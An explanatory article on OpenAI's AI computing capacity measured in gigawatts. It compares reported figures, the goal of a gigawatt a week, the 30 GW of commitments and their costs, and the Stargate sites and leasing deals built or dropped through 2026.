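# OpenAI's power capacity in gigawatts and its goal of one gigawatt a week

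## What a gigawatt of AI capacity means, and how much OpenAI had by the end of 2025

OpenAI measures its computing capacity by the electrical power its computers can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). By its own count, the company finished 2023 with about 0.2 GW, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that in several years it might add about a gigawatt every week. A month later he put its commitments at about 30 GW.

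Figures like these describe capacity at different stages. Operating capacity has power and chips and is in use. Contracted capacity is covered by a signed lease, cloud or supply agreement, but may not be built yet. Announced capacity exists only in a plan, a target or a letter of intent. The 1.9 GW is operating capacity, and most of the 30 GW did not yet exist when Altman gave the number.

### From gigawatts to chips

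A few years ago a large data center drew 10 to 50 MW (Gardizy, 2025, *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*), while developers now propose single campuses of several gigawatts. At that size, electricity is one of the hardest things to obtain. The number of chips is a poor measure of capacity, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Altman told a reporter at a Texas construction site that companies like OpenAI no longer bother to count GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (Goldman, 2025) recounts the exchange and describes the gigawatt as shorthand for how much compute (computing power for training and running AI models) a company can sustain.

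A gigawatt measures the rate of energy use, so the total energy a data center uses depends on how long it runs. A data center drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. The average US household bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *How much electricity does an American home use?*, so a gigawatt-year matches the consumption of about 810,000 homes. The EIA's slightly lower figure for 2024 gives about 840,000. Actual use is somewhat below this, because capacity is the most a data center can draw and some chips are idle some of the time.

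Facility power is everything a data center draws, including cooling and lighting, while IT power is the part that feeds the computing equipment. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is building a campus for Stargate, the $500 billion US data-center program that OpenAI announced with the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank in January 2025. Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power there. The research group Epoch AI estimates the facility power at about 2 GW, because Texas summers are hot and the campus will recirculate its cooling water, which takes more electricity than letting it evaporate. The difference of about 0.6 GW is as much as OpenAI reported for its whole fleet at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) also warns that companies do not consistently use either measure when they report capacity.

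The number of chips that a given amount of power can run is easiest to work out for Abilene, the first Stargate campus, which is also in Texas. The builder, Crusoe (2025), announced eight buildings with a total of 1.2 GW, each with room for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips, or 400,000 in all. To compare different chip models, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the 8-bit operations per second on a chip's specification sheet by the same figure for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the full campus could hold about 1 million H100-equivalents.

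The 1.2 GW is facility power. In IT power, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 MW per building and 824 MW in total, which is roughly 2,060 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. A gigawatt of IT power can therefore run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips, while a gigawatt of facility power at Abilene can run about 850,000.

### OpenAI's capacity, 2023 to 2025

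In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer gave the company's year-end capacity as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026). Capacity roughly tripled each year and grew 9.5 times over the two years. If 0.2 GW was rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, growth during 2024 could have been anywhere from about twofold to fourfold.

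Two press accounts from September 2025 give other numbers. Gardizy, citing a person with knowledge of the plan, reported 230 MW at the start of 2024 and an expected 2.4 GW at the end of 2025. In a note to staff, Altman put capacity at "around" 230 MW at the start of 2025 and expected it to be "north of 2GW" by the end of the year. Heath (2025) first reported the note in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief*, and Goldman then quoted it.

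The 230 MW figure almost certainly belongs at the start of 2024. It rounds to Friar's figure of 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, whereas her figure for the start of 2025 is 0.6 GW. Altman may have misdated the figure or counted only some of the company's capacity; it is unclear from the reports which he did. His dates would mean that capacity grew almost ninefold in 2025, whereas it grew threefold by Friar's figures.

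The gap between the September figures and 1.9 GW is harder to explain. Both September figures were forecasts, so OpenAI may have fallen short of them. Alternatively, the figures may use different definitions. 2.4 GW is 1.26 times 1.9 GW, a plausible ratio of facility power to IT power, but neither Gardizy nor Friar specifies which kind of power she means. OpenAI repeated the 1.9 GW figure in an April 2026 memo to investors, which also credited its rival Anthropic with 1.4 GW (Quartz, 2026).

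The number of chips that 1.9 GW represents depends on the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a model that treats each uncertain step as a range. The model starts from 1,900 MW and allows 50 MW either way for rounding. It assigns a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power, the more common usage in the industry. In the remaining 10% of cases, it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove cooling and other overhead. After also allowing for error in OpenAI's figure, the model gives a median of 1,950 MW of IT power.

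Epoch AI then guesses which chips that power runs. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation, and that older chips stay in use. Dividing each chip type's share of the power by its watts per chip gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

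Epoch AI checked this estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At prevailing rental prices, that spending would have bought about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 1.14 million to 2.41 million). The agreement with the power-based estimate favors reading the 1.9 GW as IT power, because reading it as facility power gives only a little over 1 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, though their ranges overlap.

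OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical power because its chips improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives medians of 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. That is about a fourfold rise each year, while gigawatts rose about threefold. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times the work, or about 75% more per watt. As OpenAI added Blackwell chips during 2025, its fleet's average computing power per megawatt rose from about 640 H100-equivalents to about 920.

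Even so, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By then, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The estimates for OpenAI probably leave out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Counting those might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter, but OpenAI does not control them and cannot switch them to research.

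### Whether revenue tracks compute

Friar published the capacity figures to compare them with revenue, writing that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Her revenue figures are annualized recurring revenue (ARR), the rate of sales at one moment scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue was lower, at $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The annualized rate is the fairer comparison with year-end capacity. The table combines Friar's figures with Epoch AI's medians, and the last two columns come from dividing those figures.

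| Year-end | Capacity | ARR | H100-equivalents | ARR per GW | ARR per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | 103,000 | $10 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | 386,000 | $10 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | 1,743,000 | about $10.5 billion | about $11,500 |

OpenAI's revenue tracked its capacity closely when measured in gigawatts, but much less closely when measured in computing power. Computing power rose 17-fold while revenue rose tenfold, so revenue per H100-equivalent was about 40% lower at the end of 2025 than two years before. Epoch AI estimates that research and training, rather than serving customers, took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and more than half in 2024.

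Any two quantities that triple every year will rise together, and three data points cannot show which one drives the other. Friar's post supports both explanations. She firmly believes that more compute would have brought customers and revenue faster, but she also writes that revenue funds the next wave of compute, and that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) took that last remark to mean that the company ties data-center investment to growth milestones, in which case demand comes before capacity. Revenue cannot be the whole cause either. The $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 exceeds its revenue that year, so investors must have covered much of the bill. A popular product attracts both investors and customers, so its popularity could increase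 compute and revenue at the same time.

The best evidence for Friar's view is unmet demand, because new capacity turns into sales quickly if customers are waiting for service. Altman said in Abilene that everything then under construction would still not satisfy demand for ChatGPT, though he was promoting the program at the time.

Anthropic's growth suggests that a better product can raise revenue far faster than anyone can install chips. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. There is no sign that its capacity also more than tripled in that quarter, and its deal to rent a whole data center from Elon Musk's xAI came only in May. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does, which inflates its revenue but hardly explains a tripling in one quarter. The figure of $10 billion per gigawatt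 fairly describes OpenAI at three past dates, but it is a poor basis for forecasting sales from planned gigawatts.

### Rented capacity and the pace of 2025

OpenAI owned almost none of the hardware behind these figures. It rented from cloud companies, principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out Nvidia chips. Friar presents this as policy, saying that OpenAI relied on a single provider three years earlier, now spreads its contracts over several, and keeps its balance sheet light by "partnering rather than owning". At Abilene, for example, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimates that only 206 MW of IT power was running there at the end of 2025, about a ninth of OpenAI's total, so most of the year's growth came from other sites. Renting spares OpenAI much of the up-front cost of construction, but the speed of its expansion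 depends partly on other companies' builders and lenders.

OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, going from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. That is about 25 MW a week, up from about 8 MW a week in 2024. At the 2025 rate, a gigawatt takes 40 weeks, so Altman's goal of one every week is 40 times as fast. Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power, so OpenAI was adding the equivalent of one building every four weeks. A gigawatt a week would mean adding nearly ten buildings every week.

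## The goal of a gigawatt a week and the 30 GW of commitments, September to November 2025

Altman announced the goal of a gigawatt a week on September 23, 2025, in *Abundant Intelligence*, a short post on his blog. OpenAI and Nvidia had announced plans for 10 GW of data centers the day before, and OpenAI (2025) named five new Stargate sites the day of the post.

### The argument of "Abundant Intelligence"

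Altman writes that use of AI has grown astonishingly fast. He expects this growth to continue because he thinks smarter AI will drive the economy and almost everyone will want more AI working for them. He adds that people may come to see access to AI as a human right. Serving these users and training better models both take compute, so a shortage would force a choice between uses. In his example, 10 GW might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, but not both. He says nobody wants to make that choice, so he proposes to build "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week".

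This argument supports more compute but not any particular rate. Altman offers the 10 GW examples with a "maybe" and no calculation, and the same reasoning would support a gigawatt a month. A larger supply might not end the hard choices either, if demand grows as fast as he expects. His better evidence of scarcity came from OpenAI's own products. In a post on X that November, partly reproduced by CIOL (2025), he cited usage limits and delayed features as signs that the company was already short of compute.

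Altman concedes that the project will be extremely difficult, will take years to reach the weekly rate and will require innovation in chips, power, construction and robotics. The post does not include a date for reaching the goal, a list of sites, a cost or a source of power. He promises to discuss plans and partners over the following couple of months and financing later in the year.

The most awkward omission is power, since the goal is measured in gigawatts. In a policy paper from the same month, OpenAI (2025) noted that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, or more than 8 GW a week. So a country can build power plants at several times the rate Altman wants for data centers. This comparison makes the goal look somewhat easier than it is, because solar and wind farms produce their full rated output only part of the time, while a data center needs power at every hour. A source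 told Gardizy that gas would probably supply the largest share of power for OpenAI's planned sites.

OpenAI later put less emphasis on scale. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) opens by saying that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large", then discusses what the infrastructure makes possible and at what cost.

### The staff note: 250 GW by 2033

Heath reports that Altman went further in a note to staff the same week than in the public post, setting a target of 250 GW by 2033. Altman also described a new industrial compute team and said the rate of a gigawatt a week was several years away. He gave a motive that is not in the post, writing, "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies." Gardizy, who quotes this passage, takes it to refer to Google and Meta.

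Gardizy puts 250 GW at about a third of peak electricity demand in the United States. Microsoft's entire Azure cloud ran on about 5 GW at the end of 2023. Before the Nvidia announcement, OpenAI had contracts that would give it around 8 GW by 2028, almost all of it for Nvidia hardware.

At the note's goal of one gigawatt a week, going from 2 GW to 250 GW would take 248 weeks, or nearly five years. To meet its other goal, 250 GW by the end of 2033, OpenAI would have to reach that rate by about the end of March 2029. Each gigawatt added before then would let it reach the rate a week later, so the contracts for 8 GW would extend that deadline by only six weeks.

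The deadline is later if OpenAI can eventually build faster than a gigawatt a week. Capacity would reach 250 GW at the end of 2033 if it grew by 84% every year from 1.9 GW, which is slower than the yearly tripling of 2024 and 2025. On that path, OpenAI would not pass a gigawatt a week until 2032, but it would have to add about 114 GW in 2033, or more than two gigawatts a week.

### The October figures: 30 GW and $1.4 trillion

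On October 28, 2025, in a livestream with OpenAI's chief scientist, Altman tried to clear up what he called confusion about the buildout. He said OpenAI had commitments of "a little bit over 30 gigawatts", a financial obligation of about $1.4 trillion over "the next many years" (OpenAI, 2025). He said of the goal of a gigawatt a week, "We're not committing to this yet," and added that it would be some time before OpenAI could afford to start. He left the subject of energy for another occasion.

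Near the end, a viewer asked how much revenue the $1.4 trillion would require. Altman answered that OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year, from businesses as well as consumers, and from new products such as devices.

On October 29 Altman described the $1.4 trillion as the total cost of ownership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. That term normally covers running costs as well as buying equipment. On November 6 he said the "many years" would be eight, as both CIOL and techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025) reported. The $1.4 trillion therefore covers spending until about the end of 2033, the same year as the 250 GW target, but pays for only 30 GW.

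Spread evenly, the sum comes to $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI expected to pass by the end of 2025. Altman gave no yearly schedule, and the spending is unlikely to be even. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Has $1.4T in Data Center Commitments, and a Separate $600B Target* cites a later goal of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. An even pace would reach about $900 billion by then.

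Other people also stated the figure with more certainty as they repeated it. In techpartner.news' account of the November post, OpenAI was "looking at" commitments of about $1.4 trillion. By January 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the company "has committed to spending" nearly that much, through "often circular partnerships". Altman's word on the livestream, "obligation", was already a strong one for what OpenAI had signed.

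### The deals behind the 30 GW

Altman did not break down the total on the livestream. Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*, reported that the total included OpenAI's deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and other partners. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, and Broadcom helps other companies develop their own chips.

| Partner | Date in 2025 | Capacity | What OpenAI gets | Legal form |
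|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July | up to 4.5 GW | data centers with chips | agreement worth over $300 billion over five years |
| Nvidia | September 22 | at least 10 GW | chips and networking | letter of intent |
| SoftBank | September 23 | up to 1.5 GW within 18 months | data center sites | development partnership |
| AMD | October 6 | 6 GW | chips | definitive agreement |
| Broadcom | October 13 | 10 GW | chips of OpenAI's own design | term sheet |
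| Microsoft | October 28 | not given in GW | cloud services | purchase of $250 billion |

The four deals that Axios names add up to 30.5 GW, which fits "a little bit over 30", so Altman may have added the headline figures. The match could also be a coincidence, since other sums are possible. Adding the three chip deals to the 8 GW that OpenAI already had under contract gives 34 GW, or about 32 GW without the capacity already running.

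The commitments differ greatly in legal form. Nvidia's was a letter of intent, which records what two companies plan to agree and normally leaves either free to walk away from the main deal. In the joint announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Nvidia "intends to invest" up to $100 billion, in steps as each gigawatt was deployed, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. More than two months later, an interviewer asked Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, how much of the 10 GW was locked in. She replied, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Nvidia had also left the deal out of its sales outlook and warned in a quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, that there was "no assurance" of a final contract.

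The Broadcom deal was somewhat firmer. OpenAI (2025) announced a signed term sheet, which sets out the main terms before a full contract, and planned to install the chips between late 2026 and the end of 2029. The two companies also had older agreements on developing and supplying the chips. But Broadcom's management treated the 10 GW as a shared direction, with little of it due in 2026, according to the investor site Dolphin Research's summary of Broadcom's December earnings call.

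Of the three chip suppliers, only AMD had what OpenAI (2025) called a "definitive agreement". AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the first part by deploying one gigawatt and further parts as its purchases approach 6 GW, provided AMD's share price also reaches set levels. The companies did not disclose what OpenAI would owe if it bought less than 6 GW. Fortune (2025) reported that the Broadcom deal has no investment or stock component.

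Contracts with Oracle and AMD cover 10.5 GW. The other 20 GW, from Nvidia and Broadcom, had been announced. By this count, about two-thirds of the "commitments" were not fully contracted when Altman gave the total.

Adding up the deals also risks counting the same capacity twice. A gigawatt of chips inside a gigawatt of data centers is one gigawatt of capacity, even if separate deals cover the chips and the data centers. At Abilene, for instance, Oracle was installing Nvidia racks. OpenAI planned to put Broadcom's racks in "partner data centers" as well as its own. Briefly's *Stargate isn't big enough yet to make OpenAI-AMD-Nvidia work* similarly names Oracle as a likely host for AMD's chips.

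The overlap may be smaller for Nvidia. Kress said that OpenAI's existing purchases went through Microsoft and Oracle, whereas the new deal would let it buy directly. That suggests the 10 GW came on top of the Nvidia chips in Oracle's buildings. If everything Oracle builds under the July agreement held chips from the other three deals, the four deals would total 26 GW instead of 30.5 GW.

The gap between the chips OpenAI had announced and the data centers to house them is larger. The three chip deals cover 26 GW, while in September OpenAI counted nearly 7 GW of planned Stargate capacity, including the Oracle and SoftBank sites, Abilene and projects with CoreWeave. Microsoft could house some of the rest, but OpenAI had still announced far more chips than data center capacity to run them.

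### What a gigawatt costs, and what 52 a year would cost

Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives about $47 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates from the period are similar, although they do not all measure the same thing. techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* puts the cost of building and equipping a data center at more than $40 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center could cost $50 billion to $60 billion, with Nvidia's products making up more than half (Reuters, 2025).

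Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems and run by one of the largest US cloud companies, costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and operate. That works out at $42.5 billion per gigawatt over five years. Renting appears to cost more. If Oracle delivers all 4.5 GW for $300 billion, OpenAI will pay about $67 billion per gigawatt, presumably including Oracle's profit.

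Huang's estimate also shows why critics called the Nvidia deal circular. Nvidia's $100 billion investment, spread evenly over 10 GW, is $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would sell more than $25 billion of its own products for each gigawatt, so its investment would return to it as sales. OpenAI or its partners would have to find the remaining $15 billion or more per gigawatt elsewhere.

On the livestream, Altman said he would like to bring the cost down to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life, less than half of Epoch AI's figure for the same period. He expected the savings to come from innovation across the supply chain, including robots that help build data centers, but did not estimate how much each change would save. The cost had not visibly fallen by August 2026, when Nvidia's investor materials put total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt,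 according to Fortune (2026). Newer chips do more work per watt, so the cost of computing can fall even if the cost per gigawatt does not.

A gigawatt a week is 52 GW a year, and the yearly bill depends mostly on whether Altman gets his price:

| Cost per GW | Source of the figure | 52 GW a year | 250 GW in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Altman's hoped-for cost | $1.04 trillion | $5 trillion |
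| $47 billion | October 2025 commitments | $2.4 trillion | $11.7 trillion |
| $50 billion to $60 billion | Huang's range | $2.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion | $12.5 trillion to $15 trillion |

The $1 trillion a year in Axios's headline therefore depends on the cost of a gigawatt falling by more than half. At the October cost, OpenAI would spend its entire eight-year commitment of $1.4 trillion in 30 weeks if it built a gigawatt a week.

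OpenAI would also have to keep spending after it reached 250 GW, its target for 2033. If equipment lasts five years, a factory producing 52 GW a year can sustain a fleet of 260 GW, and at that size all of its output would go to replacing worn-out or outdated machines. Replacement should cost less than new construction, because buildings and power connections last longer than chips, and owners can keep old chips running for more than five years. But chips make up more than half the cost of a gigawatt, so OpenAI would still have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to stay at 250 GW.

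## What was signed, built and dropped in 2026

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed its 2029 goal of "securing" 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States. It had added more than 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The 10 GW was contracted capacity, most of which was not running.

Epoch AI surveyed the US Stargate sites by satellite in April 2026. It found seven sites with a little over 9 GW of planned facility power in total, and only Abilene was operating. On April 17, Epoch AI estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW because it judged that four of the eight buildings were in use. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW, about 3% of the planned total. OpenAI had much more than 0.3 GW overall because it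 also rents capacity outside Stargate.

OpenAI did not list the contracts behind its 10 GW. Amazon accounted for 2 GW of the recent additions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*. In facility power, the seven sites nearly reach 10 GW, and Amazon's 2 GW would take the total past it. In IT power, however, the six largest sites total only 6.7 GW, so OpenAI would have needed well over a gigawatt from other providers beyond Amazon's 2 GW.

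### The seven Stargate sites

The table combines Epoch AI's April survey with later entries in its data center directory. Most of those entries date from July 2026, but the Abilene entry is from November and the latest image of the Michigan site is from March.

| Site | Operating (IT power) | Planned (facility power) | Planned (IT power) | Expected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
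| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | 824 MW | November 2026 | on-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | none | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | November 2028 | on-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | none | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | end of 2028 | on-site fuel cells running on gas |
| Milam County, Texas | none | 1.2 GW | 857 MW | end of 2028 | mostly new generation and storage |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | none | 1.3 GW | 902 MW | end of 2028 | grid, 70% solar, wind and batteries |
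| Saline Township, Michigan | none | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | end of 2028 | grid, with batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | none | under 0.3 GW | not listed | unknown | grid |

Abilene probably reached its full 1.2 GW in November. Epoch AI's April 17 survey had forecast completion in the third quarter, and a later correction moved it to the fourth. On September 10 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Oracle gave no date for the last two.

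Epoch AI estimates that those two buildings started operating around November 1. It reasons that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 started up seven months after that. But Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's start from April to late May. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would have started in the second half of November, still within the fourth quarter.

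At 824 MW, Abilene is the third-largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it behind an Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle (1,037 MW) and xAI's Colossus 2 (946 MW). Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Abilene estimate is more reliable than that because it matches the figure Oracle gave for six buildings.

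The next site is unlikely to start operating before 2027. As of April, Vantage was due to hand over the first building in Shackelford County in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites state filings that now give February 2027 as the end of construction, and allows another six months to install and test equipment. The other nine buildings would follow by November 2028.

Several of the completion dates for the end of 2028 already allow for delay. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* notes that comparable sites have taken two to two and a half years from land clearing to a gigawatt, which would suggest about January 2028, and then adds a year. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy is due to supply full power in December 2027 but can take a year longer, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* uses the later date. The date in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* comes from the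 site's environmental analysis. Two of the four buildings there were about half roofed in July.

If the five large sites still under construction finish on these dates, they will add 5.9 GW of IT power by the end of 2028. That averages about 52 MW a week from November 2026, which is twice the rate at which OpenAI's whole fleet grew in 2025 and about a twentieth of its goal of one gigawatt a week.

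The New Mexico site has the largest planned capacity of the seven and the most visible problem. The builder, Stack Infrastructure, first planned two gas-fired microgrids (small local power networks). By July the plan was instead for up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The fuel cells still need a steady gas supply, and Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that the pipeline plans had run into problems.

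In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from obligations when events outside its control interfere. A source told Reuters that Oracle is responsible for securing the site's power and cannot end the lease. The notice would let Oracle pay the lower development-stage rent for longer if the power comes late, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle says the project remains on schedule for 2028. The notice does not prove otherwise, though Oracle evidently thought a delay likely enough to protect itself against the cost.

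### The target of 30 GW by 2030

In April an OpenAI graphic also showed the company's capacity growing to 30 GW by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026). In it, OpenAI listed just over 8 GW of its 10 GW US goal as "identified", days before announcing that it had passed 10 GW. The 8 GW figure may have been out of date by then, or OpenAI may count identified sites differently from signed contracts.

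The new target equals the 30 GW of commitments from October 2025, but its deadline is about three years before the eight-year spending on those commitments ends. If OpenAI means 30 GW in operation, the schedule is now faster. If it means 30 GW secured, as with the 10 GW goal, much of the capacity could start running well after 2030.

Even on the stricter reading, the target requires slower growth than OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025. To go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to grow its capacity by about 74% a year, whereas tripling it every year would reach 30 GW by mid-2028. At 74% a year, OpenAI would add 12.7 GW in 2030, or about 0.25 GW a week. It would then need to add 1.4 GW a week for three years to reach the 250 GW that Altman proposed for 2033.

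### Withdrawals and the Nvidia letter of intent

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and abandoned a site in Norway.

OpenAI lost less capacity from the Texas decision than it gained from Amazon alone, and Microsoft took the site. But the decision shows that an announced expansion is far from certain, even when it is next to a running campus and already has a builder.

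Nvidia's letter of intent, for 10 GW and an investment of up to $100 billion, made up a larger share of the October total. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $30 billion each to come from Nvidia and SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI would also use 5 GW of capacity on Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia systems after Blackwell, with 3 GW for inference (running models for users) and 2 GW for training.

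OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which set out these terms, does not mention the letter of intent or tie Nvidia's investment to gigawatts deployed. The new terms, with half the capacity and less than a third of the investment, seem to have replaced the old ones. Counting 5 GW instead of 10 GW for Nvidia reduces the total for the four deals behind the "30 gigawatts" from 30.5 GW to 25.5 GW.

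Much of the 5 GW in the Nvidia deal is probably for chips in data centers that OpenAI already had under contract and had already counted. OpenAI announced the Nvidia and Amazon deals on the same day. Together they would have added 7 GW if Nvidia's 5 GW and Amazon's 2 GW were both new, but OpenAI later said it had added "more than 3GW" in a 90-day period that included the announcement.

### The Ohio lease

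In August, OpenAI made its largest deal of the year, agreeing to take about 8 GW of IT power on a campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy, the SoftBank company that is also building the Milam County site, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 MW is due in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032.

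Press reports describe the same campus as 10 GW, about what 8 GW of IT power would need with cooling and other overhead. The first stage will mostly use the local utility's existing equipment. In June, Oladimeji (2026) reported that SB Energy plans 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation for the rest, which the US government would own. The power plant would cost about $33 billion and the transmission lines another $4.2 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

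The 8 GW lease counts as contracted capacity, but most of it depends on things that did not exist when OpenAI signed. OpenAI lists infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing as conditions. Only the first 800 MW, a tenth of the total, can largely avoid waiting for new power plants.

Nvidia is making the financing easier by investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and backing the debts for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandoned the lease and nobody else took the space. If SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up a loss in value of up to $105 billion.

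That is the most Nvidia could owe, and it should owe much less if the project goes well. DataCenterNews US reports that the guarantee starts in phases between 2028 and 2030 and that Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, Nvidia gets a campus that will house only its systems. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At five years per generation, a 20-year lease would cover four generations.

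### Why OpenAI turned to leasing

OpenAI already rented nearly all its computers in 2025, so 2026 mostly changed how it obtained new capacity. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a move away from Stargate and toward leasing from cloud companies, and links it to the August departure of OpenAI's data center chief. In October, Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, took over the compute and data center units, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

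The distinction between Stargate and leasing is unclear. OpenAI does not use the name Stargate in its Ohio announcement, although SoftBank, a co-founder of Stargate, owns the developer. In the April post, OpenAI wrote that financing models "may evolve" and that it cared about getting capacity on time and staying flexible.

The Ohio terms are financially attractive to OpenAI because SB Energy has to arrange the money for construction, and OpenAI starts paying rent only when completed capacity is available. If SB Energy finishes late, OpenAI does not pay rent on the unfinished capacity, but it has to manage without the computers it expected.

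Leasing protects OpenAI less against a fall in demand. The company plans to pay the rent from business growth and money raised from investors, and neither is certain over 20 years. That is presumably why SB Energy's lenders wanted Nvidia to back the deal. OpenAI also has not said who will buy the chips for the campus, which are the largest expense at hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's planned spending on compute rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a July presentation to investors, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Its turn to leasing is therefore not an attempt to spend less.

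### How much was running in late 2026

No public figure appears to exist for OpenAI's total operating capacity in late 2026, though other evidence gives a rough range. The estimates Epoch AI published in September stop at the end of 2025, for which they use OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 GW.

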